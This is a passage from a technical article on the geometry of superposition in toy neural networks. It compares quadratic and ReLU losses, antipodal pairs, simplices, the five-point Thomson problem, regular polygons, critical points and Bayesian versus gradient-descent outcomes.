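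Expanding |Wx|² gives a term |w_i|² x_i² for each feature and a term 2t x_i x_j for each pair. The pair terms are pure error, since the target contains no products of different features. Scherlis and colleagues call them "hallucinated correlations". The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so x_i x_j averages to zero and the sign of t makes no difference to the expected squared error. With the best bias, the loss is

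L = (k − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} t²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴, which is large when an input is usually zero and occasionally far from it. If an input is active with probability p and its active values are uniform on an interval centred at zero, then k = 1.8/p, which is 36 at p = 0.05.

At k = 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, both sums have a coefficient of 2. If every v_i is 1, the loss is exactly twice that of the linear network in units of σ², and the same arrangements tie. Above k = 3, an error in representing a feature's own square adds more to the loss than the same amount of interference, so accepting some overlap to represent more features can lower the loss. Sparsity cannot have this effect in the linear network, because there it rescales both parts of the loss equally.

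The effect is large for sparse data. With six equally important features in three dimensions and k = 36, storing three perpendicular features and omitting the others gives a loss of 105. Storing all six as three antipodal pairs, using vectors of squared length 0.946, gives a loss of 11.4.

Scherlis and colleagues use the feature dimensionality D_i, which they call capacity and write as C_i, to work out which features should share dimensions. They prove that the capacities add up to at most m. The interference in the quadratic loss equals 2 Σ_i |w_i|⁴(1/C_i − 1), so the arrangement of the directions affects the loss only through their lengths and capacities.

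Once the lengths have adjusted, a small increase in the capacity of feature i reduces the loss at a rate of

2 [(k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)]²

For k above 3, this rate falls as C_i grows, so capacity has diminishing returns and the network does best to divide it among several features. For k below 3, the rate rises, and the best solution gives the m most important features a full dimension each and ignores the rest. At k = 3, the rate does not depend on C_i, so if the features are equally important, any division that uses all m dimensions is optimal.

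Even with sparse data, features do not always share dimensions. With six features in three dimensions, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the other five gets its own dimension, however high the kurtosis.

### One large block or several small ones

Scherlis and colleagues call a matrix W efficient if its capacities add up to m. They prove that the directions in every efficient matrix divide into orthogonal blocks, and that the directions within a block form a tight frame for its subspace. Lengths within a block can differ, but each squared length is proportional to the feature's capacity. Earlier, in *Physical laws governing finite tight frames*, Casazza, Fickus and colleagues (2003) used a Coulomb-like force to find the arrangements closest to tight for vectors with fixed, possibly unequal lengths. A tight frame limits how long any vector can be relative to the others, and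 a vector at that limit must be perpendicular to all of them. In the terms of Scherlis and colleagues, such a vector has capacity 1 and forms its own block.

Each block's total capacity equals its number of dimensions, so it must be a whole number. This can force the quadratic model to use one large block. With five equally important features in three dimensions and k above 3, the best capacity is 3/5 for each feature, and only a block of all five features brings the total to a whole number. A triangle and an antipodal pair would also fill three dimensions, but their features would have capacities of 2/3 and 1/2 respectively. At k = 36, that arrangement has a loss of 6.70, compared with 6.42 for the single block.

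With six features in three dimensions, however, the best capacity is 1/2, which can be reached with one block of six or three blocks of two. Six directions along the axes of an icosahedron have the same quadratic loss as three antipodal pairs of the same length. Scherlis and colleagues report that their model always has one large block, apart from ignored and fully represented features, but a large block does not lower the loss here. Perhaps it appears because most tight frames do not split into perpendicular groups, and nothing in the loss steers training towards those that do.

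A ReLU autoencoder does distinguish these arrangements. With unit lengths and zero biases, three antipodal pairs have no interference when one feature is active. Six directions along the icosahedron's axes have a one-active loss of at least 2, whichever end of each axis is chosen.

Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network, varying the sparsity and the importance of one feature, and found a related difference. In their own model, that feature's capacity changed steadily between 0 and 1 where features shared dimensions. In the autoencoder, it stayed near 1/2 over a large region, which they attribute to antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

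Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder benefits from small blocks because each block can have its own scale, whereas a single large block ties each feature's length to that feature's capacity. The quadratic model gains nothing from separate scales, because its best squared lengths are proportional to capacity anyway. The ReLU pair energy gives a more direct reason, because it favours antipodal pairs even when every direction has length 1.

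But the activation function cannot be the whole explanation. Scherlis and colleagues also tried a ReLU and a GeLU (a smoother version of the ReLU) in their model, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Their model adds up its hidden values before comparing the result with the target, while the autoencoder applies a ReLU to a separate output for each feature and compares each output with its own target. A ReLU seems to favour antipodal pairs when it acts on each feature's own output, where it can remove that feature's negative interference.

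All of these networks begin with the same linear step, h = Wx, so a sphere problem based only on the number of features and dimensions would predict the same arrangement for each. The rest of the network determines the energy between directions, and therefore which shapes are optimal. The shape also affects interpretability, because if the blocks are small, some choice of axes for the hidden layer makes each neuron respond to only a few features, while in a large block each neuron may respond to many.

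## Up to two features per dimension: antipodal pairs and five points in three dimensions

The preference for antipodal pairs is easiest to study in a network with two features and one hidden dimension, where W is a pair of numbers [w₁, w₂].

### Two features in one dimension

The antipodal pair W = [1, −1] has a loss of p²/3 with zero biases. When both features are active, the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value and averages 1/3.

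The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always output the mean, p/2, for the other. The loss is then the variance of the omitted feature, p/3 − p²/4. *Emergent phases of superposition* generalizes this loss to other data as Mp − μ²p², where μ is the mean of an active value and M is the mean of its square.

The pair has a lower loss than omission when p is below 4/7, or about 0.571, and a higher loss when p is above it. At p = 0.3 the loss is 0.030 for the pair and 0.078 for omission, and at p = 0.8 it is 0.213 for the pair and 0.107 for omission.

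The same threshold appears in the fraction of variance left unexplained, which Shi and colleagues use to compare decoders. For each feature of an antipodal pair, that fraction is 2p/(4 − 3p), which is 2.6% at p = 0.05 and reaches one half at p = 4/7. A linear decoder at best leaves one half unexplained for both features at once, so above p = 4/7 the ReLU no longer makes the antipodal pair worthwhile.

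Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice in a phase diagram. They kept the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then compared the results with the calculated losses of three solutions: omit the first feature, omit the second, or store both as an antipodal pair.

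With the best bias for an omitted feature, the boundary has a simple formula. If the second feature has importance I ≤ 1, the pair has the lowest loss when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

The threshold is 0.16 at I = 0.1 and rises to 4/7 at I = 1. Only the ratio of the two importances matters, so the threshold falls back to 0.16 at I = 10. All three solutions have the same loss at I = 1 and p = 4/7.

Elhage and colleagues found the same three regions in the trained models. They call the boundary a first-order phase change. Two loss curves cross there, and the best weights jump from one solution to the other. The loss has a kink there but no jump.

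### The exact loss without biases

The theoretical diagram compares weights that Elhage and colleagues chose by hand. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, without biases. His main trick was to remove the ReLU by integrating only over inputs where its argument is positive, which leaves integrals of polynomials.

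Most of McGrath's minima resemble the hand-picked solutions, but he also found one where both weights are close to 1/√2. Both outputs are then (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the network reproduces only the average of the two features. He calls this the "confused feature" regime and finds it when the data are dense and both features are important.

The reason for this solution is that the network has no biases. Let W = [cos θ, sin θ], with θ between 0° and 90°. Nothing before the ReLU is ever negative, so the network is linear, and its loss is

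p/3 − (p²/4) sin 2θ

At θ = 0° the network omits the second feature and outputs 0 for it. Turning the weights towards 45° lowers the loss, because the overlap supplies part of the average value that a bias would otherwise provide. At 45° the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which equals the loss of a network that omits one feature and uses a bias to output that feature's mean.

For two equally important features, Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, writes out the whole loss and finds its minima. The opposite weights turn out to be slightly longer than 1, with a squared length of

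(8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p)

This is 1.006 at p = 0.05 and 1.125 at p = 4/7. Extra length helps because the network reproduces the larger feature too weakly when both are active. The extra length also moves the crossing with the confused solution from p = 0.571 to about 0.582.

Gerraty used second derivatives to show that both solutions are local minima at every density between 0 and 1. In this network without biases, gradient descent from two small weights of the same sign ends at the confused solution even at p = 0.05, where the antipodal pair's loss is about a twentieth as large. McGrath noticed the same problem when the features differ in importance, because gradient descent can reach the better minimum from far fewer starting points than the worse one. He also found that some changes between solutions are smooth, which explains a blurred area in the trained diagram near the point where the three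 regions meet.

Larger trained networks form nearly exact antipodal pairs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines a toy model in which two pairs of features have cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a ReLU autoencoder trained on correlated features switched from a circular arrangement to antipodal pairs once it had about six hidden dimensions.

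Antipodal pairs can make a method for recovering features from hidden activations look more successful than it is. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden vector as a sum of a few learned directions. The autoencoders learned a single direction for each antipodal pair. That direction matched both features almost perfectly when measured by the absolute value of the cosine, but it responded to only one of them. Removing it therefore had no specific effect on the other feature.

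### At most two directions per dimension

With more hidden dimensions, the one-active loss is zero for any set of unit directions whose pairwise inner products are all zero or negative, if the network represents every feature and the biases are zero. The maximum number of such directions in m dimensions is 2m. Kuperberg, in *An extremum property characterizing the n-dimensional regular cross-polytope*, credits this result to Rankin, who published it in 1955, and extends it to points inside the sphere as well as on it.

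A short proof removes one dimension at a time. Choose any direction u and project all the others onto the space perpendicular to u. For two of them, v and w, the inner product of the projections is

v·w − (v·u)(w·u)

The first term is zero or negative. The second subtracts a product whose factors are both zero or negative, so it is also zero or negative, and the projections still satisfy the condition. A projection vanishes only if the original direction was −u, which can appear only once. Removing one dimension therefore removes at most two directions, u and −u. One dimension can hold at most two directions, so m dimensions can hold at most 2m.

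If there are exactly 2m directions, each must have its opposite in the set, since otherwise some step would remove only one. For any u in the set, every direction v other than u and −u then satisfies both v·u ≤ 0 and v·(−u) ≤ 0, so v is perpendicular to u. The only possible arrangement is therefore m antipodal pairs at right angles to one another, which is the cross-polytope.

For a hidden layer of 30 dimensions, the limit is 60 features. Up to that number, leaving out a feature does not lower the one-active loss.

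In the Tammes problem, the largest achievable minimum distance between points is √2 for any number of points from m + 2 to 2m. Kuperberg gives an equivalent result for packing balls of radius 1: the smallest sphere that can hold m + 2 of them can also hold 2m. In three dimensions, a sixth feature can therefore join five others without increasing the worst positive interference, which remains zero.

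### Why the directions split into perpendicular blocks

A set of m + 1 directions can have zero one-active loss by forming a single regular simplex, such as three directions in a plane. With m + 2 or more, the directions must split into mutually perpendicular groups to keep the loss at zero. Kuperberg proved this in 2007, and *On Theorems of Šiňajová, Rankin and Kuperberg Concerning Spherical Point Configurations* (Alfakih, 2019) proves it using the matrix of squared distances. A direct argument from the inner products also works.

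Two directions are connected if their inner product is negative, and a block consists of all the directions joined by a chain of connections. Directions in different blocks are perpendicular. The number of blocks follows from how many linear relations each block can have, such as w₁ + w₂ = 0 for an antipodal pair.

Suppose some directions in a block, multiplied by coefficients, add up to zero. Moving the terms with negative coefficients to the other side leaves a sum with positive coefficients on each side, and both sums equal the same vector u. The inner product of the two sums is |u|², and it expands into inner products between directions, with positive coefficients. None of these inner products is positive, so u must be zero, which means the terms on each side add up to zero by themselves.

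The inner product of such a cancelling group with any direction outside it is zero, and none of its terms is positive. Every term is therefore zero, so the outside direction is perpendicular to every direction in the group. Since a chain of negative inner products joins all the directions in a block, the group must include the whole block. Every coefficient in the relation is therefore non-zero, and all have the same sign. If a block had two relations that were not multiples of each other, subtracting a multiple of one from the other would give a relation with some but not all coefficients equal to zero, which is impossible. So each block has at most one relation, up to scaling.

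A set of N directions in m dimensions has at least N − m independent linear relations, so it must contain at least N − m blocks, each with one more direction than the dimensions it spans. Sixty directions in 30 dimensions need 30 such blocks. Each block then has only one dimension, so it must be an antipodal pair. Forty-five directions in 30 dimensions need 15 blocks, which can be pairs, triples or larger simplices.

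Elhage and colleagues noticed that many Thomson solutions are tegum products, shapes whose parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, and suggested that the toy model may tend to learn such shapes because they prevent interference between the parts. For m + 2 to 2m features, the argument above shows that the one-active loss can be zero only if the features split into perpendicular parts. The parts can vary in shape. For example, three directions in a plane qualify whenever each angle between neighbours is at least 90°, so they need not form an equilateral triangle.

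### Five charges in three dimensions

On a sphere in three dimensions, five is the smallest number of points whose directions must split into separate groups. The Coulomb solution is the triangular bipyramid, which consists of an antipodal pair and an equilateral triangle and has an energy of 6.475.

*The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem* proves that no other arrangement does as well. Schwartz placed one point at the north pole and projected the other four onto a plane. After rotation, seven coordinates are enough to describe an arrangement. His program divided the relevant region of this seven-dimensional space into boxes and tried to exclude each one.

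One test uses the known solution for four charges. Any four of the five points have at least the energy of a regular tetrahedron, 3.674. If the total energy is no higher than the bipyramid's, the fifth point can therefore add at most 2.801, which excludes any box where some point is too close to the others. A second test removes boxes that duplicate arrangements considered elsewhere, up to symmetry. The last test calculates the energy at the corners of a box and estimates how much it can vary inside. If no test succeeds, the program divides the box again.

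After about six hours, only arrangements very close to the bipyramid remained. Schwartz then showed that the energy curves upwards in every direction throughout this region, so it contains only one local minimum. The program kept rigorous bounds on its rounding errors, so the calculation is a proof rather than a numerical search.

Melnyk, Knop and Smith observed in 1977 that the solution switches from the bipyramid to a square pyramid under steeper Riesz energies. *The Phase Transition in 5 Point Energy Minimization* (2016) places the change at s = 15.04808. Numerical experiments in Schwartz's earlier paper suggest that the bipyramid remains a local minimum until s is about 21.15, so a search that starts near it can miss the lower-energy pyramid.

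The switch also occurs with energies other than inverse powers. Schwartz considers the energies (4 − r²)^k, which equal (2 + 2t)^k, where t is the inner product of two points. For k = 1, every arrangement whose points average to the centre of the sphere has the minimum energy. The bipyramid is the only minimum for k = 2 to 6 and is no longer a minimum from k = 7 on.

At the exponent where the Riesz solution changes, the base of the pyramid is about 8° below the equator. As s increases, the base rises towards the equator and reaches it only in the limit.

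The ReLU autoencoder's loss depends on this small difference in height. If the base lies on the equator, the pyramid consists of two antipodal pairs and one direction perpendicular to both. All its inner products are zero or negative, so its one-active loss is zero, the same as the bipyramid's. With the base 8° lower, neighbouring corners are 88.9° apart, and the one-active loss rises to about 0.003, in units where the loss from omitting a feature is 1. So a steep Riesz energy and the autoencoder can both favour square pyramids, but with the base at slightly different heights.

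### Breaking the tie with two active features

By the argument about blocks, the only arrangements of five unit directions in three dimensions with zero one-active loss are the Tammes solutions. These have two directions at the poles and three on the equator, at least 90° apart. Spacing the three evenly gives the bipyramid, and placing two of them opposite each other with the third halfway between gives the square pyramid.

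All of these arrangements have the same loss when one feature is active, so at low density, inputs with two active features determine which arrangement has the lowest loss. The losses below are calculated directly from the model, assuming unit lengths and zero biases, and are not published results.

Suppose that features i and j are active and their inner product is −a, with a between 0 and 1. Output i is ReLU(x_i − a x_j), so its error is whichever is smaller, x_i or a x_j. Averaging the square over both values gives

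a²/3 − a³/6

Output j has the same expected error. Outputs for inactive features receive only zero or negative interference, which the ReLU removes. The two-active loss is therefore the sum of a²/3 − a³/6 over all ordered pairs.

An antipodal pair has a = 1 and contributes 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 to the two-active loss. An equilateral triangle has a = 1/2 for each of its six ordered pairs and contributes 6 × 1/16 = 3/8. The bipyramid contains one antipodal pair and one triangle, so its loss is 1/3 + 3/8 = 17/24, or 0.708. The square pyramid contains two antipodal pairs, so its loss is 2/3, or 0.667.

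| Angles between the three equatorial directions | Coulomb energy | One-active loss | Two-active loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120°, 120°, 120° (bipyramid) | 6.475 | 0 | 0.708 |
| 90°, 135°, 135° | 6.532 | 0 | 0.764 |
| 90°, 90°, 180° (square pyramid) | 6.657 | 0 | 0.667 |

The square pyramid has the lowest two-active loss in the family, although its Coulomb energy is the highest in the table. Its advantage over the bipyramid in the full loss is about p²/24 when p is small. Adjusting the lengths and biases changes the loss only by order p³, so it cannot remove this advantage at low enough density.

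Under the same limit on distances, minimizing Riesz energy gives the opposite result. *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres* (2020) considers m + k points that are all at least √2 apart, with k between 2 and m. The energy is lowest when the points form k regular simplices in mutually perpendicular subspaces that together span all m dimensions. *Log-optimal (d+2)-configurations in d-dimensions* (2019) explains that this follows easily from Kuperberg's theorem, because a regular simplex is the lowest-energy arrangement within each subspace. Under this limit, five points in three dimensions can only split into a pair and a triangle, so the triangular bipyramid has the lowest energy.

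Pairs give the network a lower loss than the triangle because the ReLU limits the error from negative interference. If the error were always the full a x_j, only the a²/3 term would remain, and the triangle would have the lower loss, 1/2 against 2/3 for the pair. But an output cannot fall below zero, so the error in output i never exceeds x_i. The −a³/6 term accounts for this limit and is largest in magnitude when the directions are opposite.

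The result therefore depends on the distribution of active values, even though the geometry of the sphere stays the same. If every active feature had the value 1 instead of a random value between 0 and 1, the error in output i would be a whenever feature j was also active. The two-active losses would then be 2 for a pair and 1.5 for a triangle, and the bipyramid would have a lower loss than the square pyramid, 3.5 compared with 4.

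For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, pairs also beat larger simplices. A regular simplex of d + 1 directions in d dimensions has a two-active loss of

(d + 1)(2d − 1)/(6d²)

This is 1/3 for a pair, 3/8 for a triangle and 10/27 for a tetrahedron, and it approaches 1/3 as d grows. A simplex of any size stores one more feature than it has dimensions. The best combination of regular simplices for storing k extra features in m dimensions is therefore k antipodal pairs, with the remaining m − k features perpendicular to everything else.

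### The triangles that remain unexplained

Antipodal pairs are common in the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, but they also found triangles and tetrahedra. By the calculation above, replacing a triangle with an antipodal pair and one perpendicular direction would store the same three features in the same two dimensions at a lower loss.

For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues drew a theoretical phase diagram that compares solutions omitting one feature with solutions containing an antipodal pair, but leaves out the triangle. Later in the paper, they call it unsurprising that an equilateral triangle should be "the optimal strategy" for three equally important and equally sparse features. At low density, however, the triangle's loss is higher, at about 3p²/8, compared with p²/3 for an antipodal pair plus a third feature in its own direction.

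The triangle still seems to do worse at higher density. At p = 0.5, with zero biases and the best common length for the interfering directions, its loss is 0.095, compared with 0.081 for the pair and single direction.

Gradient descent might instead be getting stuck at the triangle, which is a shallow local minimum of the two-active loss for three unit directions in a plane. Widening one angle from 120° to 130° and narrowing the other two to 115° is enough to lower the loss, from 0.3750 to 0.3747. Such a slight barrier would not trap a network for long, but directions that arrive near a triangle may still move away very slowly, because the loss there is nearly flat and, at low density, the forces that remain after the one-active loss reaches zero are weak.

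## Features in a plane: square, pentagon or hexagon

In a plane, at most four feature directions can avoid positive interference, and four can do so only by forming a square, with two antipodal pairs at right angles. If there are five or more features, the network must either omit some or represent them with some positive interference.

The Thomson problem is easy to solve in the plane, where the lowest-energy arrangement of N charges on a circle is a regular polygon for every N. The Coulomb energy of two charges is a convex function of the angle between them. The N gaps between neighbours add up to 360°, so the total energy of neighbouring pairs is lowest when the gaps are equal. The same argument applies to second neighbours, whose separations add up to 720°, and to all more distant pairs. Equal spacing minimises all these energies at once.

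The argument only partly applies to the ReLU energy. With unit lengths and zero biases, that energy is convex in the angle only above 45°, so equal spacing is best only among arrangements that keep all neighbours at least 45° apart. With eight features, only the octagon meets that condition, and it has a loss of 8, the same as a square with two features at each corner.

The bigger difference is that nobody tells the network what N is.

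### How many corners

In a regular polygon with four to eight corners, each direction has two neighbours at an angle of 360°/N, and all the others are at least 90° away. With unit lengths and zero biases, the interference adds up to 2N cos²(360°/N). Each omitted feature adds 1, so with n features available the one-active loss is

n − N + 2N cos²(360°/N) = n + N cos(720°/N)

The last term is −4 for a square, −4.045 for a pentagon, −3 for a hexagon and −1.56 for a heptagon. The pentagon therefore has the lowest loss of these polygons for any n ≥ 5, but its loss is only 0.045 below the square's. If N could take fractional values, the minimum would be at about 4.49, almost exactly halfway between the square and the pentagon.

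This ranking no longer holds once the network can adjust its biases. The table gives the one-active loss for six available features. The last two rows follow from Chen and colleagues' published losses, and the others were calculated directly from the same potential.

| What can vary | Square, two omitted | Pentagon, one omitted | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: length 1, bias 0 | 2 | **1.955** | 3 |
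| Lengths only | 2 | **1.802** | 2 |
| Biases of represented features only | 2 | 1.416 | **1.268** |
| Lengths and biases of represented features | 2 | 1.237 | **0.867** |
| The same, plus positive biases for omitted features | 1.75 | 1.112 | **0.867** |

The pentagon still ranks first when only the lengths can vary. Letting only the biases vary puts the hexagon first, and letting the lengths vary as well increases its lead.

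The best hexagon has directions of length 1.321 and biases of −0.618. When one feature has the value 1, its own output is 1.13, and each neighbour's output is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would be at unit length and zero bias. However, the network also outputs zero for any feature value below 0.35. The best pentagon needs a smaller adjustment, with length 1.170 and bias −0.282, and loses only values below 0.21. In both shapes, nearly three quarters of the remaining loss comes from errors in the active features' own outputs, and only about a quarter from interference.

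### The loss of a regular polygon

For a regular polygon the whole calculation reduces to one variable. Let a be the squared length of each direction, and write the bias as −ra, so that r is the value below which an active feature produces no output. Let c = cos(360°/N). If only the two nearest neighbours interfere, the loss per feature is

1 − aP + a²Q, with P = (1 − r)²(2 + r) and Q = (1 − r)³ + 2(c − r)³/c

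for r between 0 and c. The best squared length is P/(2Q), which leaves a loss of 1 − P²/(4Q) per feature. All that remains is to choose r, since a higher threshold lowers both P and Q.

The optimal values for five to eight corners agree with those of Chen and colleagues:

| Regular polygon | Loss at length 1, bias 0 | Best length | Best bias | Loss at best values | Saving over omitting all its features |
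|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pentagon | 0.955 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 | 4.763 |
| Hexagon | 3 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 | 5.133 |
| Heptagon | 5.442 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 1.749 | **5.251** |
| Octagon | 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.773 | 5.227 |

With seven or more features available, the heptagon has the lowest loss of the five shapes, but only narrowly, because the reduction in loss hardly changes between six corners and eight. The best number of corners has still moved from five to seven, although the geometry of the circle has not changed.

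### Which polygons are critical points

Training can settle at a shape only if the shape is a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and a shape with low loss may not be one. Chen and colleagues prove that when the network has two hidden dimensions, the regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, whether or not the network also omits features.

Their proof uses the symmetry of the polygon. If all lengths, biases and angles are equal, the derivative of the loss is the same for every angle. Since the angles must add up to 360°, widening one means narrowing others, which leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Setting the derivatives with respect to the length and the bias to zero then gives two polynomial equations in two unknowns, which they solved by computer.

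These polygons are also local minima when they have five to eight corners. If the polygon uses every feature, any small change other than rotating the whole figure raises the loss. The square is harder to handle because the potential is not analytic there and its curvature depends on the direction of approach.

They conjecture that a regular polygon with more than eight corners is a critical point only if the number of corners is a multiple of four. For every other number up to 203, their equations had no solution. But those equations assume that every direction less than 90° away interferes, which need not be true. In a polygon with nine corners, the second neighbours are 80° away, and a moderately negative bias stops them from interfering. The one-variable formula then applies, with an optimum at a length of about 1.62 and a bias of about −1.54. By symmetry, this is a critical point of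 the full loss. So the conjecture looks too strong as worded, although the nine-cornered polygon is not a good solution, because its saving of 5.13 is below the heptagon's.

Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features in a plane. Besides the pentagon and hexagon, these include squares with some dead corners, whose biases are so negative that their outputs are always zero. An omitted feature can have either a negative bias, which also makes its output always zero, or the positive bias 1/(2n), here 1/12.

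### Training from a square

Chen and colleagues then ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches, to see which of these critical points training visits. They drew 1,000 inputs with six available features and trained in batches of 20 for 4,500 passes through the data. They started each run at a square with a little random noise added because this sends training through high-loss critical points early on, where changes of shape are easy to see.

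The loss stayed flat for long stretches at the values calculated for the critical points, with sudden drops between them. Only a minority of the 30 random seeds had any such drop. Of the seven runs that the appendix shows, three went from a square to a pentagon, and four went from one square to another with fewer dead corners. A further example in the main text also ended at a pentagon, and no run went on to the hexagon.

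These transitions suggest why, since in each one an omitted feature with a positive bias became a represented one. A positive bias keeps the output above zero, so small changes in that feature's direction change the loss. When the bias is negative and the direction is short, the output is zero for every input, so the feature's gradient is also zero.

A pentagon whose sixth feature has a negative bias is stuck for this reason. Near that point, the loss is exactly 1 higher than the loss of a five-feature pentagon, and the sixth direction has no effect on it. If the sixth feature has the positive bias 1/12 instead, its output does respond, but Chen and colleagues found that the loss then curves upwards in every direction except rotation. Either way, there is no downhill path from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon's loss is lower by 0.37 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.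 Chen and colleagues allow that a noisy update may still carry the weights across, with low probability.

These runs began next to a square, so they don't show how often training ends at a pentagon from an ordinary random start. A second experiment used 400 runs that started from more varied weights. The same plateaus appeared, and the paper again reports no transition from five corners to six.

### The hexagon as the more complex solution

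The hexagon does become the most probable shape under Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it on T training inputs. A shape's posterior probability depends on how well it fits the data and on how large a region of weights gives the same loss. A broad region therefore receives more probability than a sharp minimum that fits equally well.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with such flat regions, turns this into a formula. Each shape has a free energy of approximately

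T·L + λ log T + constant

and the shape with the lowest free energy has the largest share. L is the average loss per input. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity: for these minima, it is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises.

A network that places six features in a plane has 12 weights and 6 biases, for 18 parameters. At the hexagon, only rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so the other 17 directions affect it and λ is half that number, 8.5. At a pentagon with a dead sixth feature, that feature's two weights and its bias can also change without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

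The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, 0.048 against 0.069 per input, and this advantage grows in proportion to T. The pentagon's advantage in complexity grows only as log T, so the pentagon can be preferred only on small datasets. By the formula, the hexagon becomes preferred above about 600 inputs, or about 445 if the constant terms are left out. Chen and colleagues estimate these terms from the prior, which favours small weights and so penalises the hexagon's longer directions.

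They checked the prediction by sampling from the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their probability. With ten datasets at each size, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 inputs. This matches the prediction well, though below about 400 inputs the samples were too scattered to classify reliably. The sampler failed at 4,000 inputs. Most chains started at a pentagon and rarely left it, and only one of them reached the hexagon.

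The SGD runs used 1,000 inputs, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, yet training stayed at the pentagon. Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a matching transition in the posterior, and their data are mostly consistent with that. The converse fails in their experiment, because the change from pentagon to hexagon appears in the posterior but not in training.

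### Polygons of data points and polygons of features

The amount of data also changes which polygon appears in ordinary training, and it can change what the corners represent. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of autoencoder, with a two-dimensional hidden layer, on datasets of limited size. The data had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and every input was rescaled to length 1. They trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

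With few training inputs, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of those inputs formed a regular polygon with one corner per input. The network had memorised its T training inputs and represented each one as a feature.

These polygons can have any number of corners. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, the network can memorise any number of training inputs that have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. The limit of about seven corners in the table above arises because the feature values there vary between 0 and 1. A memorised example always has the same strength, so a long direction and a matching negative bias can reproduce it exactly and set the outputs for all the others to zero.

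With many training inputs, five features instead formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The measured dimensionality of those five features was below the 2/5 of an isolated pentagon. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the ignored features, which each add a small amount to the denominator of the dimensionality formula. With intermediate numbers of inputs, the networks followed neither pattern cleanly, and as the number grew, their loss on new data rose before it fell.

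Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, although his networks needed about 20,000 inputs to reach the pentagon, compared with 5,000 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also varied the density and found that networks switch to representing features once each feature has appeared about ten times in the data.

He also repeated individual inputs within a large dataset. In a dataset of 30,000, an input that occurred five times took one of the pentagon's five corners and displaced a feature. When more than five inputs were repeated, five of them took all five corners and the network stored no features.

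Under the one-active loss, that number should have been seven. Several things in this experiment could explain the difference. The heptagon's total squared length is more than twice the pentagon's (14.7 against 6.9), so weight decay penalizes it more. Rescaling the inputs changes the distribution of active values, and therefore the polygons' energies. The heptagon saves 5.25 and the pentagon 4.76, but with 10,000 features that difference lowers the total loss by only about one part in 20,000, so even comparing final losses across seeds might not reveal it. And if training reaches a pentagon first, there may be no downhill path out of it, as in the six-feature network.

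### Why one derivation gives five

*Feature Geometry in Toy Models* (Jain, 2025) goes through a calculation, from a notebook by Henighan and colleagues, that is meant to explain the pentagon. The calculation compares the loss from ignoring a feature with the loss from representing F features in a regular polygon, where each output receives interference from its two nearest neighbours. The total loss is lowest at F = 5, however many features the data contain.

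The formula at the start of this section, n + N cos(720°/N), gives the same result, assuming unit lengths and zero biases. The notebook's calculation seems to fix at least the lengths, since Jain gives the theoretical limit on the overall size of the weight matrix as √5, which is the size of a matrix made of five vectors of length 1. The exact potential gives a different answer because it lets the biases go negative and the lengths grow to compensate.

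So the pentagon in trained networks does not confirm the derivation. The best-known pentagon also does not help decide between a pentagon and a hexagon, because Elhage and colleagues found it in a network with only five features, too few to form a hexagon.

### Seeds and optimisers

Jain tested the question directly by training networks with six equally important features and two hidden dimensions. The networks were trained at a "sparsity" of 0.057, which from the description must be the density p. At that density, about 14% of inputs with any active feature have more than one, so the one-active loss should be a fair but inexact guide.

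Some seeds gave a pentagon and others a hexagon. The Frobenius norm of the weight matrix levelled off at about 2.5 for the pentagon and 3 for the hexagon. Both values are a little below the 2.62 and 3.23 predicted from the optimal lengths in the sparse limit, but clearly above the √5 (2.24) and √6 (2.45) that unit lengths would give.

In a pentagon run, one feature kept a high loss and a very small gradient throughout. Jain concludes that it was stuck at a saddle point, a critical point from which the loss decreases in some directions. The analysis of the potential suggests a simpler explanation, that the feature was dead. If so, its bias would be clearly negative and its vector would be short.

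Jain next took the initial weights of a run that had ended in a pentagon and replaced only those of the feature the network had not learned, using the same feature's initial weights from a hexagon run. Training then ended in a hexagon. This is consistent with the pentagon and hexagon being two local minima, where one feature's initial weights decide which one the network reaches.

The optimiser also mattered. Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which adapt their step sizes, produced superposition, but whether they reached the hexagon depended on the combination of optimiser and seed. Plain SGD left features unlearned and produced no superposition at any setting Jain tried. Chen and colleagues did reach pentagons with SGD, but they started from a square and used data in which every input had an active feature, whereas about 70% of Jain's inputs had none. The experiments show that both shapes are reachable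 but do not measure how often each occurs.

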